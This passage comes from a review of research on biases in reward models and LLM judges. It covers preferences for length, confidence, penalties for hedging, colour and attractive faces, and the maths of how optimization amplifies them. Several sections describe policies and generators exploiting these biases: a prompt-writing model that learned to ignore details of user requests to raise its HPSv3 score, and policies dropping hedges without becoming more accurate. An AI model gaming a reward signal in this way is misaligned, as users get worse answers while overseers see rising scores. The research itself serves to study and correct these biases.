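| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance, but the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably aren't. When Soumik cut off the end of a complete answer, all five judges preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs. The Llama and Gemini judges can therefore tell when a longer answer is more complete, but they also tend to favour answers that are merely longer.

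The results depend heavily on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest value was about 0.01, for GPT-4o-mini. The paper concludes that length bias is now a much smaller practical concern, but notes that other instructions or tasks could give different results. A correlation near zero could also come from two effects that cancel out, such as credit for added content and a penalty for padding.

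Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found a much stronger relationship between length and verdict with four judges, two of which were also in the MT-Bench study. The judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and the correlation between length difference and verdict was about 0.25.

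The researchers then had the language models revise each summary until it was close to 10% of the article's length. The average length difference between the winning and losing summaries shrank from about 13 words to one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. A slightly longer summary can include an extra fact, so the original preference may have been partly reasonable. Human judgements would help show how much of it was reasonable, but Zarei and colleagues didn't collect any.

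*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes generative reward models that preferred longer outputs during training, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The developers' fixes before reinforcement learning often failed to prevent this bias once training began.

### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in mathematical solutions by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily, without changing their meaning or correctness. The longer steps consistently scored higher. Fein and colleagues found the opposite for recent models that score whole solutions, so the bias can go in either direction in mathematics.

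Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the preference for length led to worse choices. Llama-3-70B wrote 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a harder problem set, and the process reward model picked the one whose weakest step had the highest score. The chosen solutions were correct 44.8% of the time. Correcting for length raised accuracy to 49.2% and made the chosen solutions 44% shorter. When two other models wrote the solutions, the correction raised accuracy on the same problems by one percentage point or less.

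### Adding a confidence score

Confident tone is harder to isolate than length, because rewriting a passage to sound surer can also change what it claims. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by leaving the answer unchanged and adding a line with a confidence score, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The prompt explained the scale.

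They used pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in which one answer is marked as better. The main tests used ArmoRM and a language model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for each answer. The researchers compared three arrangements with the original pairs:

- The better answer appeared twice, once with high confidence and once with low.
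- The worse answer appeared twice, once with high confidence and once with low.
- The worse answer had high confidence and the better answer had low confidence.

When the two answers were identical except for their confidence scores, both models consistently preferred the one with high confidence. This is reasonable for a good answer, since a correct statement is more useful when the speaker is sure of it. But the models also preferred high confidence for bad answers, where it makes the error more misleading. In the third arrangement, they chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the confidence scores.

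In these tests, ArmoRM favoured answers that stated their confidence as a high number, but in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues edited, it usually scored the version without an affirmative tone higher. The two results are compatible because an answer that opens with cheerful agreement doesn't necessarily claim to be certain. Researchers therefore can't use how a reward model scores one form of confidence to predict how it will score another.

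Leng and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, models without this training gave a wide range of confidence scores, while models with it gave mostly high ones. In the researchers' own experiments, training against an ordinary reward model generally improved accuracy but made the models' stated confidence a worse guide to whether their answers were correct.

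Fein and colleagues also tested whether this preference depends on the reward model's ability to identify the correct answer. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They then checked whether higher-confidence versions tended to score highest on questions where the model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was weak for three models (0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B) and close to zero for the other two.

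### "I'm not entirely sure"

Fein and colleagues also tested doubt expressed in ordinary language. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the expression of uncertainty, they argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should score the four versions in this order:

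r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

A correct answer should score higher than an incorrect one, whether or not either is hedged. When both answers are correct, the direct one is more useful, but when both are incorrect, the hedged one is better because it warns the reader.

The next table shows how often each model followed the last part of this order, averaged over the four sets of questions. It also shows how much less often each model preferred the correct answer to a direct incorrect one when the correct answer was hedged.

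| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 points |

On average, all five models preferred wrong answers without the warning to wrong answers with it. The only exception on a single question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which has believable wrong answers. There, the model preferred the wrong answer with the warning 63% of the time.

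Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. This figure is more informative than a skew rate because it gives some idea of the size of the penalty. In many pairs, the hedge lowered the correct answer's score by more than its lead over the incorrect one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

The newer models lost more accuracy than DeBERTa, partly because DeBERTa did little better than chance on many of these questions even without the hedge. Still, the newer models' much stronger preference for direct wrong answers suggests that progress on benchmarks hasn't removed this bias.

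### Is a hedge a fair clue?

People who say they aren't sure are often less likely to be right, so a reward model that can't check an answer might be justified in scoring a hedged one lower. The model in the linear example uses length as a clue to quality in the same way. Whether the penalty is a bias depends on how well hedges predict errors and whether the reward model has better evidence.

Hedges written by language models are often poor evidence of the models' confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' expressions of doubt didn't reliably match their internal confidence. Training could also make informative hedges uninformative, because a policy can learn to leave out "I'm not sure" without learning the right answer.

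*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an earlier study of generative judges, gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. When the candidate was correct, adding expressions of doubt to it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 95% to 48% on one set of answers. The accuracy of the larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 95% to 92%. The judges could compare the candidate with the reference, so the added doubt was little evidence that the candidate was wrong.

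Human judges in that study based their verdicts on correctness and did not show the bias. But they had to say whether an answer was right, whereas raters who produce preference data usually say which answer they like better. A rater could recognize a hedged answer as correct and still prefer a direct one.

Fein and colleagues' results allow a more direct test for scoring-head models. Suppose a reward model estimates that an answer has probability p of being correct. A hedge should lower the score by some amount a if the answer is correct and raise it by some amount b if it is wrong. Its expected effect is

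b(1 − p) − a·p.

If a and b are both 1, the hedge should lower the score by 0.8 when p is 0.9 but raise it by 0.4 when p is 0.3. A reward model that bases its penalty for hedges on the estimated chance that an answer is correct should therefore drop the penalty, or even reward the hedge, when it estimates that the answer is probably wrong.

Fein and colleagues split the questions into those each reward model ranked correctly and those it got wrong, then compared the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer in each group. On the questions it got wrong, the model had scored an incorrect answer higher, so it presumably had little confidence in the correct one. The table shows how often the direct version scored higher than the hedged one, again averaged over the four sets of questions.

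| Reward model | When the model ranked the answers correctly | When it ranked them incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 70% | 54% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% | 91% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% | 92% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% | 74% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% | 94% |

The preference for direct answers was weaker in the second column, so the models' own judgement of the answers had some influence. But the three Skywork models still preferred the direct version more than 90% of the time. If their penalty for hedging depended mainly on that judgement, it should have fallen much further. The results better fit a general penalty for hedging.

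AllenAI-Llama-8B responded to hedges more sensibly. On PlausibleQA, it scored the direct version higher 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it hadn't. After Fein and colleagues removed much of the general penalty on hedges from all five models, each model's remaining preference also depended more on whether it had ranked the answers correctly, so the penalty had apparently obscured this relationship.

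These percentages show only which version scored higher, so the penalty could be much smaller on questions a model got wrong without changing them. The test also used a single, blunt expression of doubt on questions with one right answer. In a medical answer, for example, "this may be caused by" can be the most accurate wording, and a reward model might score it differently.

### Where the penalty comes from

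*Reward Bias Substitution* traces the penalty to human raters, citing evidence that people who label preference data are biased against expressions of uncertainty. This fits the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which cautious outputs received low quality ratings. But Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge their hedged answers, so it is unclear whether the reward models penalize hedging more than their raters did.

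*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that language models sometimes write longer answers when they are unsure, adding qualifications and explanations. A reward model could therefore learn to treat long answers as unsure, or to treat expressions of doubt as padding. Fein and colleagues' hedge adds only a few words, so a penalty for length is unlikely to explain their results.

The penalty for doubt, like the effect of length, may depend on training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured the correlation between a reward model's preferences and the number of hedging words in each answer. In the original model, this correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.34 for length. It rose to 0.26 after further training on pairs in which the preferred answer was usually longer and contained more hedges. This suggests that a reward model can learn to favour cautious wording from its training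 data, although the preferred answers in the new data also differed in other ways, and counting words such as "may" is a cruder test than adding an explicit admission of doubt.

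## Colour, brightness, detail and faces in image reward models

Image reward models differ in the brightness and colour they favour. Generators trained on HPSv2's choices produce brighter and more vivid pictures than those trained on PickScore's. Scores for faces are more consistent across models, and most tested models score attractive faces higher.

A digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. Brightness is how light the picture is, and contrast is how much its light and dark areas differ. Saturation is how far a colour is from grey. A common formula divides the difference between a pixel's largest and smallest numbers by the largest. A dull red with the values 200, 100 and 100 has a saturation of 0.5, a vivid red with 200, 20 and 20 has 0.9, and a grey with three equal values has 0. An overexposed picture is so bright that its palest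 areas reach the maximum and lose their detail.

Colour, brightness and detail can apply to a whole picture, so a uniformly vivid picture may stand out beside a duller one even if no single object in it stands out.

### Bright and vivid, or dim and plain

Yuan and colleagues trained two inpainting generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on preference pairs that different reward models had selected. They then asked GPT-4 to rate the results for brightness, composition and colour, and took higher ratings to mean brighter, more intricate and more vivid pictures.

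| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 produced the higher rating in every comparison. The colour gap was 10.6 points for BrushNet and 1.2 for FLUX.1 Fill. With another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, as the rater, all the differences had the same direction but the colour gaps shrank to 3.0 and 0.3, so the direction of the differences is better established than their size.

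Yuan and colleagues say PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. These ratings don't establish that, because they don't cover images from the generators before training. Training on PickScore may have made the pictures duller, or it may have made them more vivid, but less so than training on HPSv2 did. The colour ratings are also ambiguous, since GPT-4 could rate a picture highly because its colours are strong or because they go well together.

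The same preference can help one generator and harm another. Training on HPSv2's choices made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures unnaturally vivid and crowded, but it made FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures more pleasing. GPT-4's ratings of overall quality fit this pattern. On one benchmark, PickScore raised BrushNet's rating from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill's rating rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore.

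Adding vivid colour can improve a plain picture but spoil one that already has plenty, so a reward model shouldn't give saturation a fixed weight.

### Where the colour preferences come from

To find the source of the difference, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the pictures in 1,000 preference pairs from each reward model's training data (HPDv2 for HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic for PickScore). The table shows the average rating of the preferred pictures minus that of the rejected ones.

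| Dataset | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | +1.41 | +3.65 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic | +0.01 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

The HPDv2 figures suggest that HPSv2 learned its colour preference from its training data. The Pick-a-Pic figures are close to zero, so a reward model that matched those pairs exactly would have almost no colour preference. That can explain why PickScore doesn't share HPSv2's preference, but not why it would favour muted colours.

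The HPDv2 gap doesn't prove that raters chose pictures for their colour. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPDv2's annotators ranked pictures from ten generators and prioritised image quality over fit to the prompt. If the better generators also used stronger colours, vivid pictures would win more often even if raters ignored colour. Colour would then be a clue to quality, as length is in the linear example. GPT-4 may also have rated the better picture higher on everything, which would produce positive gaps for all three properties.

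A stronger test is to keep the pictures the same, change the labels and retrain the reward model. Cai, Qiu and colleagues did this for gender in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025). They paired generated pictures of a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, such as baking. Starting from CLIP, they trained one reward model on pairs in which the man always won and another on pairs in which the woman always won. The prompts in both cases mentioned only a "person".

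Before this training, CLIP scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher on average. Afterwards, one reward model scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher and the other scored women 0.74 higher. The pictures were the same in both cases, so the labels must have determined the direction. Real preference data are much less one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how large a bias such data would produce.

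Existing reward models show a similar pattern. In HPDv2, annotators more often preferred pictures of men for 18 of the 26 activities that Cai and colleagues could compare, and HPSv2.0, the version trained on that dataset, scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher. In Pick-a-Pic, users more often preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18 activities, and PickScore scored pictures of women 0.12 standard deviations higher. The Pick-a-Pic count could easily be due to chance, but each model favours the gender preferred in its training data.

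### Colour tints and smooth textures

Other reports of colour biases have less evidence behind them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, say that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple pictures and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. They describe these as known tendencies that generators exploit during training, but report no measurements of them.

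Shen and colleagues also say that popular reward models favour smooth pictures with little detail, citing work by the image-generation company Krea. Krea's claim, in a post quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), is narrower. It found that LAION Aesthetics, a model that developers use to select training pictures, is highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. LAION Aesthetics scores a picture without using the prompt, and its biases are not evidence about HPSv2 or PickScore.

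Krea built its generator FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs partly to avoid this look. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls oversaturated textures a known issue in image generation. This supports the view that many generators share the problem, but a reward model is only one possible cause, since a generator could also learn the look from its training pictures.

A preference for smooth pictures can be compatible with the finding that HPSv2 favours intricate ones, because detail can mean how much a scene contains or how finely each surface is drawn. A picture of a crowded market can contain hundreds of objects and still show every face with smooth, plastic-looking skin.

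Shen and colleagues' human evaluation provides indirect evidence about fine texture. Annotators judged pictures for 500 prompts and rated 8.2% of those from the generator FLUX.1 [dev] excellent for realism. After the researchers retrained the generator with their own method, SRPO, the share rose to 38.9%. The average score from HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, stayed at 0.289, while PickScore's average rose slightly, from 22.67 to 23.04. HPSv2.1 may have been insensitive to realistic texture, or it may have scored the new pictures higher for texture but lower for something else.

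### A colour picture for a black-and-white prompt

A preference for colour is clearly an error when it overrides the prompt. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026) gives an example. On a prompt for a hallway in the White House in the style of a 1960s black-and-white documentary, HPSv3 scored a colour picture 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28.

Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, this difference of 1.68 means that about 84% of raters would choose the colour picture. Accounting for the uncertainty in HPSv3's scores would bring the prediction somewhat closer to 50%. The two pictures may also have differed in ways other than colour, and a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

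Lim and Gandelsman did find signs of a wider problem. They trained a language model to write prompts for FLUX.1 [dev], using HPSv3's score as the reward. HPSv3 scored the resulting pictures higher than the generator's ordinary ones in 67.5% of comparisons. Gemini, which judged both the look of a picture and its fit to the request, picked them in only 12.5%. The researchers say the trained model learned to ignore small but important details in the request.

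None of these studies changed only the saturation or contrast of a picture, although this would be easier than changing only the length of a text. Ordinary editing software can adjust either one evenly across a picture without altering the shapes. Researchers could make five versions of each picture, from muted to garish, and compare a reward model's scores with people's choices among them. If people's preference peaked at slightly raised saturation while the score kept rising, the model would be overweighting saturation. Prompts that ask for fog or faded film would show whether the scores favour muted colours when the request calls for them.

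### Attractive faces and human raters

Researchers have traced the bias furthest for faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested people, reward models and generators in turn.

The researchers first asked 47 people to rank the four faces in each of 20 sets. They told participants that an AI had generated all the pictures, but two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

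The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so that differences between real and generated pictures could not affect it. Participants tended to rank the photograph with the face they found more attractive above the other one, whether they were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Chance is an unlikely explanation for these results, but the p-values don't measure the size of the effect. The association was stronger for aesthetic preference than for fidelity (p = 0.028).

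The fidelity result is the clearer evidence of overweighting. A face's attractiveness can reasonably affect which picture a person thinks looks better, but it shouldn't affect a judgement of fidelity, because a plain face doesn't make a photograph less faithful.

This evidence has two main weaknesses. Participants rated the faces after ranking them, so ranking a picture first may have led them to rate its face as more attractive. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or pose, although none was labelled blurry in the dataset.

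### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They treated the real and generated pictures as two teams and rated them with Elo, a system from chess that moves points from the loser to the winner after each contest. Both teams started at 1,500 points, and they ran the simulation 10,000 times with the contests in different orders.

In one version, the generated team had more attractive faces, with an average rating of 67.9 against 34.1 for the real team. The generated team finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of contests. In the other version, the real team had more attractive faces, with an average of 63.5 against 53.7, and finished 12 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 52% of contests.

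The gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first version as in the second. If each point of attractiveness adds the same amount to a team's lead, that amount is about 3 Elo points, and two equally attractive teams would finish about 19 points apart, with the generated pictures ahead. Participants apparently gave the real photographs no credit for being real, perhaps because they couldn't tell the generated faces from real ones. The simulation therefore can't show whether an attractive face would also outweigh an obvious defect.

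The researchers also chose the teams using the participants' own ratings, which the rankings may have influenced. They say the simulation demonstrates a possible weakness, and they don't claim to have measured distortion on any existing leaderboard.

### How reward models score attractive faces

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ photographs with a diffusion autoencoder, which can strengthen or weaken one learned attribute of a picture. They made four versions of each photograph for each of 40 attributes, such as "young", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive", or 16,000 pictures in all. Each reward model scored every picture with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between the score and the strength of the "attractive" edit. MPS is a reward model trained on several separate aspects of preference.

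| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Position among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

In a straight-line fit, the strength of the edit accounts for about 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores and 9% of the variation in ImageReward's (the squares of their correlations). These shares apply to pictures of the same faces with one attribute changed, and would be lower in a more varied set.

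The researchers also tested CLIP and LAION Aesthetics, neither of which was trained on preference pairs. Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with either model's scores. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are both built on CLIP, so the pattern probably came from their preference training.

ImageReward's lower correlation may come from how its developers collected their data. They asked annotators to describe pictures and rate them numerically, then rank them by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Users of the Pick-a-Pic web app only had to click the picture they preferred. This explanation fits the difference between the two instructions in the human study, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its architecture and training pictures.

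The correlations generally fell when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture, and ImageReward's disappeared. A detailed caption gives a reward model more to compare with the picture, so the general appeal of the face may have less influence on the score.

An edit for attractiveness can also change age, make-up or picture quality, so these results don't isolate attractiveness. The researchers therefore ran a test on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3, the only one of these reward models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and another collection in which people had rated faces from 1 to 5.

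They also ran a regression that drops the weaker predictors of the score as a penalty increases. Attractiveness stayed in until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. So attractiveness predicts HPSv3's scores better than the other labelled attributes do. But the cause could be a difference that nobody labelled, such as better lighting in portraits of people whom annotators found attractive.

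The evidence also doesn't show whether reward models exaggerate their raters' preference. The people in the ranking study had not labelled the training data, and they didn't judge the edited pictures. The reward models may have learned a preference about as strong as that of the original raters.

### "A photo of an unattractive face"

Mannering and colleagues next fine-tuned one generator against the reward model HPSv2.1 and another against the reward model PickScore. They scored the generated faces with a separate model, which they had trained on human labels to predict attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicted attractiveness rose for both generators.

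The most revealing test used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The researchers applied ReNO, which raises the reward model's score by adjusting the random noise a picture starts from, without changing the generator. They produced 5,000 pictures with each of three generators, using 20 steps per picture.

With the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The adjusted pictures scored higher than the originals even though the originals matched the prompt and the adjusted ones showed the opposite. With SDXL-Turbo, which had followed the prompt less well, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

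This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because attractiveness rose when the researchers changed the pictures to increase their scores. It still doesn't prove that HPSv2.1 responds to attractiveness itself, because the changes might have removed distortions or smoothed the skin, which could make a face more attractive. Either way, a user who asked for an unattractive face would get the wrong picture.

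The adjusted faces also changed in apparent gender and age. In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female according to an automatic classifier, and only 3 changed from female to male. Nearly all the faces that moved to another age group became younger.

### Correcting the score

The researchers' proposed correction adjusts the score after the reward model has produced it. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

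Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁.

A negative β₀ subtracts points for attractiveness. For example, if β₀ were −1, a face rated 0.9 would lose 0.7 points more than one rated 0.2. The constant β₁ shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which picture wins.

To find the two values, the researchers minimized

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ·I(A; Ŝ).

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. I(A; Ŝ) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness reduces uncertainty about its corrected score. It is zero if the two are independent. The weight λ sets how much change to the scores the researchers accept to reduce that dependence.

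They fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and the five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and from about zero to 0.11 after. The uncorrected correlations were lower than in the editing experiment, probably because these pictures varied in many more ways.

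The correction takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the reward model, but a lower correlation between attractiveness and score doesn't by itself mean the score is better. A generated face with misshapen eyes is both less attractive and lower in quality, so removing the correlation can also remove part of the score that reflects quality. To check this, researchers would need to compare the corrected scores with careful human judgements of fidelity.

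The correction also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which agreed with the labels on only 81% of held-out celebrity photographs. The researchers intend the correction for prompts that don't mention attractiveness. When a prompt does mention it, the reward should depend partly on attractiveness.

### Salience or a halo effect?

Mannering and colleagues attribute the human preference to a halo effect, in which the face influences how people judge the picture. Results under the fidelity instruction support this explanation, because participants ranked attractive faces higher even when they had to judge image quality. They also tended to rank faces they found trustworthy higher, although the evidence for this was weaker. The paper also cites a study by Dominique Makowski and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to judge attractive faces to be real photographs.

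Some participants may have ignored the instruction and ranked the pictures by how much they liked the faces. Attractiveness would then have influenced their rankings without changing their view of the pictures' fidelity. A separate rating of fidelity would help show whether this happened.

The case for salience is weaker. An attractive face may draw attention, but so may an unusually unattractive one, and the researchers neither tracked where people looked nor varied how conspicuous the faces were. Salience and a halo effect predict different results for a set with one plain face among three attractive ones. The plain face should do better than it does in a mixed set if standing out helps, but it should still come last if there is a halo effect.

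Participants who took longer showed less of the bias, though this trend was not statistically significant. Such a trend would be expected if salience has more influence on quick decisions, but a halo effect might also weaken when people look more carefully.

The distinction between a halo effect and salience matters less for the reward model, which learns only which picture raters chose, than for developers collecting new data. Clearer instructions might reduce a halo effect, while showing each picture separately for a fixed time might work better against salience.

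### Race and gender

A person's apparent race can influence these scores, as well as their attractiveness. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, starting with pictures of people from different groups and using prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimization with HPS, a classifier labelled 89% of the pictures that had shown non-White people as showing White people, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP.

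Optimizing for PickScore also made pictures more sexualized, especially those of women. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The researchers also compared scores for matched pictures of people who differed mainly in race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, several models tended to give higher scores to pictures of whichever gender more often holds that job in the United States.

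Some of these figures may be imprecise. The race classifier used CLIP, which can make systematic errors, and the matched pictures sometimes differed in details such as earrings or the background. Cai and colleagues tested HPSv2.0 on pictures of everyday activities and found little difference among seven ethnic groups and no overall preference for White people. The bias may therefore depend on the pictures and prompts as well as the reward model.

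A reward model that does well in a test for one feature may still have a large bias on another. ImageReward had the weakest preference for attractive faces in Mannering and colleagues' test but one of the strongest shifts towards White faces here. Bias can also differ between versions of a model. HPSv2.0 clearly favoured men in Cai and colleagues' test, while HPSv2.1 slightly favoured women.

### Majority taste and the user's request

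A position paper by Wenqi Marshall Guo and colleagues argues that rewarding a universal idea of beauty limits users' control. Reward models give lower scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions, so a generator trained on those scores may be less likely to produce them when asked. An illustrator might deliberately ask for an ugly villain, a harsh flash photograph or a room in drab colours.

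One possible reply is that reward models are supposed to reflect what most people like. If a user asks only for "a harbour" and most people prefer it in strong colours, a vivid harbour is a sensible default, because a generator has to choose some level of saturation and the popular level will please more users than a random one.

But if 60% of users prefer the vivid version, a generator that always produces it gives the other 40% a picture they like less. Raters often disagree about which picture is better, so such minorities are probably common. Offering pictures with different looks would serve these users better than offering several versions of the most popular look.

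The appeal to majority taste is weakest when the prompt specifies how the image should look. If a user asks for black and white, other people's preference for colour is irrelevant to whether the image is right.

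## How optimizers amplify a reward model's bias

A reward model that slightly favours long answers does little harm when it only ranks existing answers. But when developers train a policy against its scores, the same preference can double the length of the answers users get. How much a feature such as length changes depends on its weight in the score, how much it varies across the starting model's outputs, and how hard the developers optimize.

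### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model, π_ref:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

To find the best policy, define a new distribution over outputs y,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

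β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*. Training therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. With β = 0.05, if one output scores 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 7.4.

Now suppose that part of the score is w·φ, where φ is a feature such as length and w is its weight. Suppose also that φ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² among the starting model's outputs, and that it is independent of the rest of the score. After training, the density of φ is proportional to

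exp(−(φ − μ)²/(2σ²) + wφ/β).

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance, and the feature's mean shifts from μ to μ + wσ²/β.

For example, suppose the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the reward model adds 0.002 to the score for each token. With β = 0.05, the average answer becomes 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 100 tokens longer. Halving β doubles this increase to 200 tokens.

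The preference behind this shift is tiny. An answer that is 50 tokens longer than another scores 0.1 higher, so the reward model predicts that people will choose it 52.5% of the time. A test on preference pairs could easily miss a preference this small, yet it moves the average answer by two standard deviations.

*Reward Bias Substitution* points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of outputs identically can therefore still produce different policies, so a skew rate can't predict how much longer the answers will become.

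The same reasoning applies to the odds of a feature that is either present or absent, such as a list. If a list adds w to the score and is independent of everything else, training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(w/β). Suppose the starting model uses a list in 20% of its answers and w is 0.1. With β = 0.05, the share rises to 65%, and with β = 0.025 it rises to 93%. Such training mostly strengthens tendencies that the starting model already has, so a feature that appears in only one answer in a thousand would rise to 0.7% with β = 0.05.

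### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If the reward and the feature are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an output whose reward is u standard deviations above average has an expected feature value ρu standard deviations above average. The selected output has the highest of n rewards, so the expected shift in the feature, in standard deviations, is ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

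| Candidates | Expected highest score, in standard deviations | Shift in the feature if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

With 16 candidates and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the selected answer is about 26 tokens longer than average. This gap grows slowly as candidates are added, and even 1,000 candidates don't quite double it.

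Reinforcement learning can amplify the bias much more than best-of-n sampling can. In the earlier example, length contributes 0.1 to the standard deviation of the score. If the correlation between length and score is 0.3, the score's standard deviation is 0.33. Best-of-n sampling would then need tens of billions of candidates to lengthen answers by 100 tokens.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports the same contrast for a policy whose better answers tended to contain a particular bias. Annotators had no preference for the bias itself. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised its frequency from 20% to 60%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 19% to 100%.

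### Quality rises too, but by less

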